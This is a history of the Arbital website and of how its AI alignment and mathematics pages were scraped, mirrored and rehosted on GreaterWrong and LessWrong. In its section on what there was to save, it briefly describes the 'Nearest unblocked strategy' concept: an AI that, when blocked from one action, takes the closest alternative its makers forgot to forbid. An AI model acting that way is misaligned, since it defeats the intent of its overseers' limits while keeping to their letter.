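# How Arbital's AI alignment pages were preserved and rehosted

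## What Arbital was and how its pages were built

Arbital was a website, at arbital.com, for explaining difficult subjects through short linked pages. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence and a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed it in 2014, and the programmer Alexei Andreev began building it with him in 2015. Much of its writing concerns AI alignment, the problem of building advanced AI systems that pursue the goals their makers intend, and much of the rest is mathematics. The project stopped in 2017 and the site slowly decayed. People can still read the pages because volunteers copied them in 2019 and the team behind LessWrong, a discussion forum where Yudkowsky has long written, moved them into its wiki in 2025.

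### From the proposal to the end of the first version

Andreev's *Arbital postmortem* (2018) is the fullest history of the project. He wrote it from memory, and Yudkowsky and two other colleagues reviewed it. In the summer of 2014, Yudkowsky proposed to Andreev that they build software to map knowledge. Andreev looked for earlier attempts, found a great many defunct ones, and declined. He changed his mind in January 2015, having found no better startup idea. Yudkowsky designed the product and Andreev wrote the code. By that summer they had a plan in five stages: explanations, debate, notifications, page ratings, and user scores, called karma. They hoped the first stage alone would produce a better Wikipedia, where each page explained one concept and the software chose a reading order to suit each reader.

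Arbital's team most wanted to explain AI safety, but they reasoned that a site devoted only to that subject, and written mostly by one author, would never be widely used. So in 2016, around the time Eric Rogstad and Stephanie Zolayvar joined, they made mathematics the main topic. Yudkowsky wrote a guide to Bayes' rule (the theorem for how much new evidence should change a belief) to show what the platform could do, and Nate Soares of MIRI wrote one on logarithms. In August the company raised $300,000 from about nine investors.

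Growth was still far too slow, and before the end of the year the team turned from explanation to discussion. In December alexei and Eric B (2016), in *Arbital as single conversational locus*, presented the new aim as a remedy for the decline of LessWrong. Their best guess was that LessWrong would at some point become an archive and Arbital its official replacement, and they offered to help carry the content across. (Content did eventually move between the two sites, a little over eight years later, in the opposite direction.)

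Early in 2017 Andreev burned out, took a month off, and came back no longer believing in the plan. Rogstad and Zolayvar wanted to continue with it, and after a long discussion they left, which ended the first version of Arbital. Andreev spent the rest of the year on Arbital 2.0, a blogging platform with new code that he never finished, then began closing the company and handing its software to MIRI. When he announced in *What's up with Arbital?* (2017) that the first approach had failed, he was still fairly sure the old site would stay up, because Yudkowsky was still writing alignment pages there and relied on its features.

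Arbital failed mainly because few people would write for it. Nearly everyone the team asked liked the idea of reading intuitive explanations of mathematics, but almost nobody would spend the time to write them. At its height, by Andreev's recollection, Arbital had about a dozen regular writers, who each added a few pages a week, and between 50 and 200 readers a day. Most of those readers were redirected from Yudkowsky's earlier guide to Bayes' theorem. One person the team had asked to write mathematics pages commented under the *Arbital postmortem* that an answer on Math StackExchange, unlike an encyclopedia article, had a known reader and brought quick thanks. Andreev also blamed the team's dependence on Yudkowsky, who decided most features and was for a long time the only serious user. Commenters on *What's up with Arbital?* pointed instead to how closed the site felt to newcomers, and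 Andreev granted that the team had probably made a mistake there, though he could not say exactly when.

### What there was to save

The LessWrong team estimates in *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong* (2025) that Yudkowsky wrote about a quarter of a million words on Arbital, mostly on alignment. A typical page names and explains one idea. The page on the orthogonality thesis explains the view that an agent of any level of intelligence could pursue any kind of goal. Another, "Nearest unblocked strategy", describes an AI that, when its makers forbid one course of action, takes the closest alternative they forgot to forbid. Writers elsewhere can use these terms and link to Arbital instead of explaining them, but those links are exposed to link rot, in which links stop leading to the intended page.

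Other people's work is harder to measure but easy to find in the indexes that one of the later copies preserves. Arbital's page list by editor puts the logarithm pages under Soares's name, along with much of the introductory group theory and the page on corrigibility, the property of an AI that lets its developers correct it. Volunteers wrote whole sections of the mathematics: Patrick Stevens on groups, Kevin Clancy on order theory, Jaime Sevilla Molina on complexity theory, and Mark Chimes on the axiom of choice. Arbital's page list by likes also includes Adele Lopez's work on geometric algebra and a series by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano under the heading "Paul Christiano's AI control blog". Some of this material also existed elsewhere. The description of "Nate's ruminations", for instance, calls it a mirror of blog posts. Some pages had little lasting value, such as the "playpen"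 pages where users tried out the editor.

The lists show one name beside each page, which undercounts the contributors. The stored record for *Arbital*, the page that introduced the site, lists eight contributors.

It is hard to give a firm total for Arbital's pages, partly because the software also stored users, questions, answers and comments as pages. *Understanding AI alignment research* (2022) describes a dataset of alignment writing that includes 223 articles from arbital.com, but its compilers may not have collected every article. The change log gives a rough sense of activity on the site. Its entries for the introductory page are numbered as high as 23,220, so if the whole site shared a single numbering sequence, writers and readers made about 23,000 recorded changes.

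### A page taken apart

The introductory page, Andreev's *Arbital* (2015), is a useful example because its raw record survives in a scrape, a copy of a site that a program makes by downloading its pages or data from outside. The record is a long list of named fields, including a title, a one-sentence teaser that Arbital called the "clickbait", 5,201 characters of text, the number of the current edit (33, from August 2016), a count of 2,591 views, the names of the 25 users who liked the page, and the identifiers of thirteen "child" pages beneath it. Arbital's software assembled the page that readers saw from these fields. In *Arbital scrape v2*, the LessWrong user emmab published code that rebuilds the readable pages from saved records without contacting arbital.com.

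Every page had two short names, an alias and an identifier. The alias was readable, such as `Arbital_page`, and an author could change it provided no other page had taken the new one. The identifier was a code of a few letters and digits, such as `16x`, and it never changed. Arbital's help page on the basics gives an example of a permanent link, which reads `/p/16x/Arbital_page/?l=3j3` after the site's name. The first code identifies the main page, the alias makes the link readable, and the code after `l=` selects one version of the page. Links could also use the alias alone. Anyone who moves the pages and wants old links to work therefore needs a table of both names for every page and a way to handle the `l=` code.

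Authors wrote the text in Arbital's extended version of Markdown, a light notation in which, for example, asterisks around a word put it in italics. In the introductory page, `[1zq Arbital's guide to Bayes' rule]` makes a link with the author's own wording, while a bare `[4d6]` makes a link that displays the title of page 4d6, which a program has to fetch from that page's record. Links to pages that did not exist appeared in red, and authors used these redlinks on purpose to mark concepts that still needed an explanation. Pairs of percent signs enclosed notes, hidden answers to exercises, and passages that only some readers would see. When a user asked how the percent signs worked, someone replied under Arbital's guide to its Markdown that the syntax was arbitrary, "makes no sense and NEEDS TO GO". The syntax stayed, and anyone who wanted to display the pages elsewhere had to write a program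 that could interpret it.

A lens was one of several versions of a page on the same subject, which Arbital showed as tabs. *Arbital features* (Andreev, 2015) gives the example of derivatives, where the main page might use limits and formal notation and a lens might use tangents and plenty of pictures. Each lens was a separate page with its own identifier. A summary was the short text that appeared when a reader hovered over a link. A page could have several summaries, perhaps a brief one and a technical one. If the author wrote none, Arbital used the page's first paragraph.

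Requisites were the most ambitious part, and the hardest to build. A requisite is a page that another page teaches or assumes, so that a page on integrals might require the page on derivatives. For each reader, Arbital kept a state for every requisite: not known, known, or wanted. Readers set these by ticking a box at the foot of a page or answering a short questionnaire, and finishing a page on a path changed them too. A path is a fixed sequence of pages that teaches one concept. An author could set the order by hand, or the server could work one out for a particular reader. In the second case, according to Arbital's description of the algorithm, the program

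1. listed the requisites the reader wanted to learn and struck out the ones already known;
2. found, for each of the rest, a page that taught it, using a scoring function that preferred pages with fewer requirements of their own;
3. took the requirements of those pages and repeated the process;
4. flattened the resulting tree into a line, so that every requisite came before the pages that needed it.

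If two pages each required the other, the program broke the cycle arbitrarily. The team spent a long time on this system, too long in Andreev's view, and had only about 30 pages to test it on.

When Arbital turned to discussion, it added claims, which are propositions on which readers record a probability or a degree of agreement. Each claim had its own page, usually with the proposition as the title. One claim on Arbital's list is that an off-Earth colony "would be about as useful as a warm scarf" against the risk from AI. Votes showed user names, and an author could embed the voting bar in any number of other posts. Likes were separate from votes, and Andreev told users to like a page that did its job well, even if they thought its conclusion was false. Comments appeared in two tiers below the page, or beside a passage that the reader had selected.

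### Text and running software

Arbital ran on a server program written in Go and kept its records in a MySQL database. In the reader's browser, Angular 1 code turned a record into a page. By 2017 Andreev already considered the technology somewhat obsolete and the code bloated with features nobody needed.

The main question for preservation is how much of a page still works once the server and database are gone. A static copy is a set of finished HTML files that can be displayed without a database or server program. The table shows what such a copy can hold in principle.

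| Part of the page | What a static copy can hold | What needs a live server and database |
|---|---|---|
| Body text, notes, hidden answers | All of it, after a program has converted the markup | Editing |
| Formulas | All of them; a script in the browser draws them | Nothing |
| Summaries | The text, and the hover display if someone writes a script for it | Editing |
| Lenses | Every version, as tabs or separate files | Adding a new one |
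| Redlinks | The red link | Its change to a working link when someone writes the page |
| Comments | Those that existed on the day of copying | Posting and replying |
| Likes, votes on claims | Names and values on the day of copying | Casting or changing a vote |
| Requisites | The list of what a page teaches and assumes | The record of what each reader knows |
| Paths | A sequence in one set order | A sequence worked out for one reader |

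Text that changed with the reader doesn't fit neatly into the table, because the source contains all the words but choosing which ones to show depends on the database. In the guide to Bayes' rule, for example, readers who had not asked for the rule's wider implications saw a box offering three pages on its basic form, with a button to begin, while other readers saw a different offer. In one later copy of Arbital's Markdown demonstration page, the box has lost its condition and its button. It still lists the three titles, but the commands `wants-requisite` and `start-path` appear next to them as plain text.

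## The original site after the project ended

Arbital's pages survived at first because arbital.com stayed online after the project ended in 2017, until the LessWrong team moved the content in February 2025. For about the first two of those years, most of the pages were hosted nowhere else. Hardly anyone seems to have maintained the site. By the end, visitors could do little except read the pages, and sometimes they couldn't read them.

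### Who was responsible for it

In spring 2017 the site belonged to Andreev's for-profit startup. When a commenter under the *Arbital postmortem* asked what Yudkowsky's official role had been, the answer was "Advisor". MIRI was even less involved. It got a private test version at the end of 2015, but nobody there except Yudkowsky used it until many months later.

That spring Andreev told readers of *What's up with Arbital?* that the platform was almost certainly "not going away". He said that Yudkowsky still depended on it, and that MIRI would probably adopt the software for its own use if the venture failed completely. This promise was weaker than it sounds, because it relied on one author continuing to need the site, and MIRI could use the software privately without hosting anything for the public. The old site might also have lost its address, since Andreev was inclined to put Arbital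 2.0 at arbital.com, though he added that he would probably find another domain for the new version if people were still using the old one. He also told a user who wanted open commenting that new features for the old Arbital were a low priority.

By January 2018 the venture had failed. Andreev wrote in the *Arbital postmortem* that he was shutting down the company and that all its software and intellectual property would go to MIRI. Neither he nor MIRI seems to have announced that the transfer was complete, but it probably went through, since the LessWrong team worked with MIRI to move the pages in 2025 and waited for Yudkowsky's approval before redirecting the old addresses.

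It is much less clear who was supposed to keep the site working. By then Andreev was working alone and burnt out. No public statement names a maintainer at MIRI or explains who paid for the hosting. MIRI had good reason to care about Yudkowsky's writing, but much less reason to employ a programmer for an ageing website. The record is thin, but it looks as though nobody was responsible for maintaining the site, even though it had an owner.

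### The code that nobody published

In 2017 a commenter asked Andreev to consider open-sourcing the platform. He replied under *What's up with Arbital?* that he couldn't while he was building a similar commercial product, but would happily release everything if he ever had to stop. He stopped the following January and said a release was likely because several people, including an investor, had asked for one. One commenter wanted a private copy of Arbital for writing about where to donate money, and offered to supply the documentation and setup scripts others would need to run their own copies.

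There is no evidence that anyone ever published Arbital's code. The public repository `arbital-scrape` holds only emmab's own program. Nobody has explained why the code was never released. One likely reason is that Andreev repeated his promise to release it just as he was handing it over to MIRI, so keeping the promise became MIRI's decision.

Publishing the code would not have been enough to run a second Arbital, which would also have needed the contents of the database. According to a commenter in 2017, Arbital's content carried a CC BY-SA licence, which lets anyone copy and adapt a text if they credit the author and pass it on under the same terms. However, the content was difficult to obtain in bulk.

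At least one contributor, the mathematics volunteer Patrick Stevens, asked for a data dump (an export of the stored content) and heard that it was "Too Difficult". Stevens mentioned this roughly a year later, in a comment thanking emmab, who had published a copy of the site in *Arbital Scrape* in June 2019. The comment doesn't include who refused or why it was difficult. The hard part may have been separating the public material from the rest, since the database held user accounts as well as articles, and Arbital had also offered private areas on their own subdomains. The export itself is unlikely to have been hard, because MySQL comes with a standard tool for it. Or perhaps nobody had the time. Either way, a volunteer who wanted a copy of the site in 2018 had to download it page by page.

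### What visitors found

Andreev described the site in 2017 as mostly stable and sometimes a little slow. Several of his readers had a worse time. One opened the index pages for mathematics and AI alignment, saw nothing, and wondered whether Arbital worked in that browser at all. The reply was that pages could take up to 30 seconds to load. Another reader, on a fairly powerful computer, described the wait in stages:

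1. for about ten seconds, a blank page with a navigation bar and no sign that anything else was coming;
2. then an extra panel, after which the browser window stopped responding for perhaps another ten seconds;
3. finally, some content.

These indexes were probably the worst case, because each listed the pages of a whole subject. Even so, the frozen window suggests that part of the delay came from Arbital's code running on the reader's machine, which a faster server would not have fixed. Andreev had come to think that the ready-made interface components he had chosen, from Google's Material design, were too heavy.

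The *Arbital postmortem* says the team had to tune the software continuously to keep loading times decent. After the project ended, there was no team left to do this. A commenter who recommended the alignment index in early 2018 warned that it loaded slowly, but another said the guide to Bayes' rule had finally made the subject clear to them and their daughter.

By June 2019 emmab found the site "unusably slow" and hard to search, and so made the copy. A commenter who tried to open a dialogue on Solomonoff induction, a mathematical theory of ideal prediction, got only an error from arbital.com. The text still existed, since emmab's second copy, finished by 28 June, included it, but readers could not tell that from the error message.

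The next dated report comes almost five years later, from Oliver Habryka, who leads the LessWrong team and had worked at Arbital for a while in 2017. In *Proposal*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern quotes Habryka's remark that Arbital was "going through another round of slowly rotting away". Its search was broken, and restrictions in Google App Engine, which hosted the site, made the fault very hard to repair. In *Blog Posts*, Gwern dates the exchange to 24 March 2024. "Another round" implies that the site had deteriorated before, and perhaps that someone had patched it in between. Habryka was already thinking about moving everything to LessWrong.

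Eleven months later, the LessWrong team announced that it had imported Arbital. *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong* describes the original site as one where nobody could register or log in and pages loaded slowly, if at all.

These reports all come from people who were annoyed enough to write about the problems, and nobody seems to have published measurements. The 30-second wait reported in 2017 and the "unusably slow" site described in 2019 could be the same speed, reported by people with different amounts of patience. There is better evidence that the site lost functions. Registration worked in 2017 but had stopped working by 2025, and search was hard to use in 2019 and broken in 2024.

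### Whether the site was read-only

Nobody appears to have decided to make arbital.com read-only in its last years. In spring 2017 Andreev was inviting people to use the current version. When a commenter complained that an attempt to create an account had failed, he answered that registration was working. His January 2018 announcement that the company was closing included no plan to close the site to editors.

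The next firm evidence about accounts is the LessWrong team's description from February 2025. If authors could not log in, they could not edit under their own names, so editing had effectively ended by then. The team wrote that anyone who had tried the site in "the last few years" might have noticed its problems, which suggests they were not new, but this doesn't show when logins failed or whether they failed for everyone at once. In the same announcement, the team used "read-only" to describe the limited form in which LessWrong imported features such as paths and requisites, not the state of the original site.

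Arbital had no planned freeze, so each page stopped at whatever edit it had reached. A freeze would have given authors a chance to finish their drafts and anyone copying the site a definite last version. By default, readers could only propose comments, which the page's author had to approve. Once authors could no longer log in, they had no ordinary way to approve any proposals that were still waiting.

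### Why a database site decays

Arbital generated each page from its database each time it was loaded, so a page could appear only while every part of the system worked. Every part depended on something outside Arbital's control. A hosting company could stop supporting an old version of a programming language, or an outside service could change how other programs must connect to it. The stored text would be unharmed, but part of the site would stop working until a programmer updated the code.

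The site may have lasted so long with so little attention because it ran on App Engine, where Google ran the machines and customers supplied only the programs. But any repair had to fit what Google allowed, and Habryka did not say which restrictions made the search hard to fix. Anyone fixing it would have needed access to the hosting account and the unpublished code, as well as some knowledge of a large program that its main author had stopped working on years before.

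A static copy has far fewer parts that can break. Someone still has to pay to host it, but moving it to a new host only requires copying a folder. emmab's copy also opens from a reader's disk, although it relies on the MathJax script to draw the formulas. While arbital.com was still running, emmab asked people not to download its pages again without good reason.

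## The 2019 scrape and the static copies

The first public copies of Arbital came from emmab, who in June 2019 wrote a program to download the site's pages and convert them into files that open in any browser. emmab did not have Arbital's code or access to its database, but the program could request the same structured data that Arbital's server sent to readers' browsers for each page.

### How the program worked

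The data arrived as JSON, a plain-text format in which every value has a named field. The files for Andreev's introductory page, whose identifier on Arbital was `3d`, make it possible to reconstruct the steps:

1. The program requested the page's data from arbital.com and saved the reply as `3d.json` in a folder named `raw`.
2. It read the saved file and swapped Arbital's codes for readable names, so that the processed record has "Arbital" where the page's identifier should be.
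3. It converted the text to HTML and saved the result as `Arbital.html` in a second folder.
4. It left formulas in their source notation, for the MathJax script to draw when a reader opens the page.

Each processed record gives the addresses of the new HTML file, the original page on arbital.com, and the raw data. Anyone moving the pages would need a table matching old names to new ones, and the copy already contains most of it.

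The program could not replace every code. One user who liked the introductory page appears only as "130", and the page's change log identifies several child pages only by codes, such as `1sn` and `3yw`. According to the log, editors removed those pages from beneath the introductory page in 2016. Other pages that were removed in the same way but still exist elsewhere on the site have readable names, so the leftover page codes probably belong to deleted pages, for which the program had no record.

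The raw data also has gaps. The program could not reach private areas or other people's drafts because Arbital's server treated it as an ordinary visitor, who could propose an edit to the introductory page but not make one. Earlier versions of the text are missing too. The change log gives the date and author of each edit, sometimes with a short explanation, but the record contains only the current wording, and its edit history field is empty.

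Keeping the raw files was probably emmab's most useful decision. Any program that converts thousands of paragraphs of unusual markup will get some of them wrong. With the raw data, a programmer can fix the program and rebuild every page without contacting arbital.com. If emmab had kept only the HTML, each fix would have meant downloading the pages again from a server that was already struggling. In the second version, emmab added one line of code that turns downloading off.

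### The two versions

An archive list on GreaterWrong, an alternative site for reading LessWrong, dates the second version to 25 June 2019. The list goes back to the evening of 19 June and doesn't include the first version, so that version must be older, but its exact date is uncertain.

The first version was already a set of plain HTML files that people could browse on their own computers. Some pages were missing, including the dialogue on Solomonoff induction, and the formulas didn't display properly. It came without source code, but emmab offered to tidy up the program and publish it if anyone was interested, and at least one commenter was. Another said they had a similar project nearly ready, and emmab suggested waiting to see which was better.

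The second version included the source code and its git history, a record of changes to the program. emmab also fixed the formulas and link formatting, added missing pages, and linked the copied pages to one another. The person hosting a mirror of the site installed the new version and confirmed that the formulas now worked.

A short page on Arbital often relies on five or six others to explain its terms. If a copy's links to those pages still led to arbital.com, readers would keep landing on the slow site they were trying to avoid.

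At least part of the copy on GitHub Pages (a service that publishes static files as a website) is newer than either June version. The change log for Andreev's introductory page includes two edits that a user proposed on 23 September 2019, so somebody, presumably emmab, downloaded that page again on or after that day. At least one person could therefore still use an account on the original site that month, so the complete login failure that the LessWrong team described in February 2025 came later.

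A copy from 2019 is probably close to the final state of the site. The change log's entry numbers rise from 5,981 at the end of January 2016 to 21,168 at the end of December, but only from 22,411 in March 2017 to 23,220 in September 2019. If the whole site shared one sequence, users made about 15,000 changes in the last eleven months of 2016 and only about 800 in the two and a half years after March 2017. Few of those 800 can have come in the three months between the second version and the September download.

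### Where the copies went

emmab and one other LessWrong user put the scrape in four places:

- Google Drive, as a file to download;
- Mega, another file host, which emmab added with the second version;
- GitHub Pages, as a website;
- obormot.net, as a website that the other user hosted.

The posts for both versions link to the same addresses on Google Drive, GitHub Pages and obormot.net. Either emmab and the mirror's host replaced the old files with new ones, or emmab later changed the links in the first post. Either way, the first version no longer seems to have its own address, though its code should still be in the git history. This is a small loss, since the second version did everything the first did and more.

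It is less certain which of the four still work. Both websites outlasted the summer of 2019. The GitHub Pages copy contains data from that September, and the mirror later moved to its own subdomain of obormot.net, where search engines have indexed its pages. There is no similar evidence for the Google Drive and Mega files. A shared file depends on one person's account and can disappear unnoticed because search engines rarely list it. But anyone who downloaded the file in 2019 has a complete copy, including the raw data and the program, and could put it online again.

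### Licences for the code and the text

When a reader asked emmab to add a licence to the source code, emmab let people choose between two, MIT and the Unlicense. The MIT licence lets anyone use, change or sell the program as long as they keep its copyright notice. The Unlicense puts the program in the public domain, without that condition.

At first emmab distributed the code only in the downloadable file, not on GitHub, out of worry that people would run it against arbital.com. Readers downvoted the comment explaining this, and emmab offered to reconsider. Soon afterwards emmab put the code on GitHub, but said the reason was having learned what Arbital's licence was. It isn't obvious why the licence on Arbital's text should affect a program emmab had written. Perhaps emmab wanted to keep the program and the copied pages together, and needed to know that republishing the pages was allowed.

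emmab's comment doesn't name the licence. Arbital had a page about it, "Arbital content license", which Eric Bruylant, who edited several of the site's help pages, placed under Andreev's introductory page on 20 July 2016. The best evidence for the terms is still the commenter who in 2017 gave them as CC BY-SA, the Creative Commons licence that Wikipedia also uses. Creative Commons has issued several versions of it, and which one Arbital used is uncertain.

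If the commenter was right, emmab and the mirror's host didn't need to ask anyone for permission. The licence even allows people to sell what they copy or adapt, but they must credit the authors, link to the licence and say what they changed. The authors can't withdraw the licence from people who follow its terms. Such a licence was valuable for a site like Arbital, where by 2019 it was hard to tell who was in charge and could have answered a request.

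Crediting contributors is the only condition for republishing a page that takes some care. The indexes leave out most of them, so anyone republishing a page should take the names from its stored record.

### One page in two copies

Bruylant's page "Arbital's next pillar: Discussion" is a good example of what the static copy loses. It explains the team's shift from explanations to discussion and uses several of Arbital's additions to Markdown. The copy on obormot.net has ordinary headings and links, so the program handled standard Markdown well enough, but it left many of Arbital's own commands unconverted. The version LessWrong now hosts has the same text, but a later program interpreted the commands.

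| Markup in Bruylant's text | Purpose | obormot.net copy | LessWrong version |
|---|---|---|---|
| `[toc:]` | Insert a table of contents | The command, as plain text | No trace of the command |
| `%%note: ... %%` | Hide a side remark until the reader asks for it | The whole remark in mid-paragraph, with its percent signs | A numbered footnote |
| `%%hidden(Parts of this pillar): ... %%` | Hide a passage behind a button | The command, then the passage in full | The passage without the command |
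| `[arbital_claim claims]` | Link the word "claims" to a page | The command, as plain text | The word "claims" |

Unconverted notes hurt readability most. Bruylant's list of good discussion habits includes stating probabilities, separating claims, and stating cruxes (the points a disagreement depends on). On LessWrong, a small 5 follows "claims" and the sentence continues. On obormot.net, a long remark about tagging claims comes between the second habit and the third, so a reader may well forget that the sentence was a list. The hidden passage is also confusing, because its closing percent signs appear four subsections after the opening ones.

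Readers who don't know Arbital's markup can also mistake Bruylant's own words for a command. The page mentions `[epistemic status:]` tags, which writers put on a post to show how sure they are of it. The tags have the same brackets and colon as `[toc:]`, but they are part of the text and also appear in the LessWrong version.

Still, the copies preserve every word of the page. The obormot.net copy even has a comment from Eric Rogstad, who suggested changing "has some resistance to Eternal September" to "is resistant to Eternal September". Eternal September is when newcomers join an online community too quickly to absorb its customs. The text already has Rogstad's wording, so someone evidently accepted the suggestion.

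The static copy's indexes preserve claims less well than notes. In the index by editor, Arbital's entry for a post on consciousness research lists the claims discussed only as three codes, starting with `[claim([6xd])]`. In the index by tag, the Arbital entry for a post about finance likewise lists `[claim([6th])]` and two other codes. Readers have to look up each code to find out what the claim is.

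One commenter thanked emmab for the scrape and added that Arbital's special wiki features had never made its content more than about 30% more valuable than ordinary publication would have. By that estimate, a plain copy keeps most of the value, and Bruylant's page supports this, since a patient reader can follow all of it. The estimate is less plausible for pages that depended on votes or on a reading order tailored to each reader.

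The faults in Bruylant's page can also be repaired. The saved data keeps Arbital's markup intact, so a programmer could modify emmab's program to turn `%%note:` into a footnote and then rebuild the pages. The licences allow this, and the LessWrong version shows that the conversion is possible. Nobody seems to have done it for the obormot.net copy.

### Arbital pages in research datasets

Arbital's text also survives in machine-readable collections that researchers built. Kirchner, Smith, Thibodeau and colleagues gathered alignment writing from many sources to map the field. They concluded that the field was growing quickly and that several subfields were developing in parallel. The count of 223 Arbital articles comes from their 2022 paper, *Researching Alignment Research*, which has also circulated as *Understanding AI alignment research*.

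According to the paper, the articles came from an "export option" on the site. This is surprising, since Patrick Stevens had asked for a data dump and not got one. One possible explanation is the "Arbital archive" page, which Arbital's list of help pages describes as an archive of all the site's public content. Bruylant added it in June 2016. If it offered a download, part of what Stevens wanted may have existed all along, perhaps in an outdated form. It may equally have been an index for browsing, which would leave the export option unexplained.

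A later collection, the *AI Alignment Research Dataset*, comes from StampyAI, the volunteers behind the question-and-answer site AI Safety Info. Its description gives a total of 14,271 entries and does not list Arbital as a source, but its files, under the name *alignment-research-dataset*, include a 3.72-megabyte file named `arbital.jsonl`. The dataset's fields also include an "alias", as Arbital's own records did.

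The file's size gives only a rough idea of how many pages it holds. Yudkowsky's quarter of a million words would take up about 1.5 megabytes, which leaves room for a good deal of other people's writing, even allowing for field names and links. If the file held only 223 pages, they would average more than 16,000 characters each, over three times the length of the introductory page, so it probably holds more pages than the 2022 collection.

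StampyAI publishes the dataset under the MIT licence, which is much less restrictive than CC BY-SA. A licence on a collection doesn't override the terms that authors set for their own texts. If Arbital's pages are under CC BY-SA, anyone who reuses them from the dataset must still follow that licence.

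## The GreaterWrong viewer

On 28 June 2019, less than three days after emmab posted the second scrape, a LessWrong user called clone of saturn announced a viewer for Arbital at arbital.greaterwrong.com. It was an addition to GreaterWrong, a site that clone of saturn had built for reading LessWrong. GreaterWrong's archive list shows 55 points for the announcement and 40 for emmab's post.

### An independent site for reading LessWrong

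GreaterWrong dates from February 2018, when LessWrong was moving to new software called LessWrong 2.0. In *An alternative way to browse LessWrong 2.0*, saturn (2018) presented GreaterWrong as another way to browse the same posts and comments, fast even on cheap computers and phones. (The user clone of saturn went by "saturn" on the old LessWrong.) Said Achmiz, another LessWrong user, designed the themes and wrote much of the code that runs in the browser. Bloom, in *GreaterWrong Meta*, names the two as the maintainers and says they work independently of the main LessWrong project.

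They had no special access to LessWrong's database. GreaterWrong relies on LessWrong's API, a set of requests that one program can send to another to get data. When someone opens a LessWrong post on GreaterWrong:

1. the reader's browser asks GreaterWrong's server for the page;
2. GreaterWrong's server gets the text and comments through LessWrong's API;
3. GreaterWrong's server turns them into a page in its own design and sends it to the reader.

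The API had no documentation. When a programmer wanted to use it, clone of saturn replied under *An alternative way to browse LessWrong 2.0* that the way to learn it was to read either site's source code and watch the requests in Chrome's developer tools. emmab later got Arbital's data in a similar way.

Some readers doubted that GreaterWrong should exist, and one asked why anyone would build a second site that did the same thing instead of improving LessWrong 2.0. Another, called Error, replied that the people who are best at running a service aren't always the best at designing its interface, so readers gain from having a choice. Habryka agreed, and said that what the team had learned from GreaterWrong would make LessWrong's own design significantly better. They weren't discussing preservation, but Error's argument applies even more strongly to Arbital. Its text was fine, but its interface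 had become almost unusable, so readers needed someone to supply another one.

### Where the viewer gets its pages

GreaterWrong's usual method could not work unchanged for Arbital. clone of saturn had already added a view of the Effective Altruism Forum by November 2018, but that forum had just adopted LessWrong's software, so GreaterWrong could send it the same kinds of request. Arbital ran on entirely different software, on a server that was slow and sometimes returned errors. The viewer could have worked in any of three ways:

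- it could request each page from arbital.com whenever a reader opened it;
- it could request a page the first time somebody wanted it and keep the result;
- it could hold a complete copy from the start, either emmab's or one that clone of saturn had made.

GreaterWrong's maintainers list Arbital beside the two forums on the site's About page but don't explain where the Arbital pages come from. Several pieces of indirect evidence suggest that they come from a complete copy, but this isn't settled.

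The most direct evidence linking the viewer to the new scrape comes from a commenter who had got an error from arbital.com when trying to open the dialogue on Solomonoff induction. On 28 June, the day the viewer opened, this person wrote under emmab's first post that the new scrape included the dialogue and "can be viewed on the GreaterWrong version". Read literally, this means that the viewer displays the scrape, but it could mean only that the dialogue was readable in both places. The commenter may also have been guessing about the connection.

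The dates fit the literal reading, since a programmer with a working site and a complete set of Arbital's data in JSON could plausibly have added a viewer in three days. But another commenter under the same post had been working on "something similar" before the second scrape came out. If that was clone of saturn, the viewer may use separately downloaded data, and the timing would be partly a coincidence.

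The viewer's speed is better evidence against the first method. A viewer that requested every page live would have to wait for arbital.com before showing anything. Vladimir Nesov, a long-standing LessWrong contributor, wrote in early 2025 that the viewer didn't have the original site's loading problems, at a time when the LessWrong team was describing arbital.com as slow to load when it loaded at all. His experience doesn't rule out the second method, since a page that somebody had opened before would also appear quickly.

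The second method is possible in principle because GreaterWrong's program keeps its own database on the server. By default, the database can grow to 16 gigabytes, more than 4,000 times the size of the Arbital file in StampyAI's dataset, so it had enough room to store every page.

How the viewer gets its pages matters because the LessWrong team planned to redirect arbital.com's addresses to its own wiki after the import. If the viewer holds a complete copy, neither a redirect nor a shutdown of the old site affects it. If it requested pages live, it would have been unable to load new ones once the old server stopped supplying data. Popular pages would still open, but any page that nobody had visited in time would be gone, which would make the damage harder to notice.

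Search engines were still indexing readable Arbital help pages on the viewer in April and August 2026. This makes it even less likely that the viewer relies entirely on live requests to Arbital, though two help pages aren't enough to show that the whole collection is there.

A stored copy from June 2019 would also lack anything users added to Arbital later, but they probably added so little that the exact date hardly matters to most readers.

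### What it gave readers

GreaterWrong's server does much of the page assembly that Arbital left to the reader's browser, so the browser receives a more complete page. One early user wrote that GreaterWrong suited readers who open many tabs, while LessWrong 2.0 suited those who click around within a page. According to this user, readers who open many tabs want pages to load instantly and "hate loaders/expanders/spinners". Arbital pages suit this habit well because readers can open explanations of unfamiliar terms in new tabs and return to them later.

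The viewer also has GreaterWrong's reading tools. Readers can choose among nine visual themes (up from six in early 2018), set the text width, and adjust brightness and contrast. The About page covers all three sites, and some of the features it describes, such as an inbox and an editor for new posts, make sense only for the forums.

Reading Arbital on GreaterWrong requires no account, so the most serious complaint people made about the site in 2018 doesn't apply. They objected that anyone who logged in had to trust its server with a LessWrong password. clone of saturn explained that the server kept the password only long enough to forward it, and agreed that the worry was reasonable.

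The viewer helped writers mainly by giving them an address to link to. Its page "Arbital page: Basics" keeps Arbital's permanent identifier, `3j3`, in its address. When someone saved a page, Arbital's software replaced every alias in the page's links with the matching identifier, and it restored the aliases when someone opened the page for editing. The saved text therefore doesn't depend on names that an author might have changed, and a viewer that uses the same identifiers can connect the pages directly.

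In the viewer, the Basics page's explanation of permanent links still gives the page's own permanent link as an arbital.com address. Those links kept working when authors renamed pages, but they depended on Arbital staying online. Links to the viewer likewise work only while GreaterWrong keeps its domain and server.

### What it left out

In a comment on the LessWrong team's February 2025 announcement of the import, Nesov called the viewer "highly useful". Habryka replied that it lacked a large fraction of Arbital's features, including claims, the controls for choosing between lenses, and many smaller parts of the interface that had taken the team a lot of work to import.

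The Basics page illustrates the first problem. On Arbital it was a lens of the help page "Arbital page", so readers would have seen it as a tab. In the viewer it is a separate page, linked from a list of seven child pages at the bottom of the main page. The other six cover narrower subjects, such as aliases, titles and drafts. The list doesn't mark Basics as another version of the page the reader has just finished, although its one-line description, "Explaining the basic features of an Arbital page", is a fair hint.

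This hardly affects readers of a help page, but on a subject such as derivatives, a reader who found the formal version too hard might give up without scrolling down to the one with pictures.

Without claims, a reader sees a proposition and the text around it, but not which users agreed with it or how strongly.

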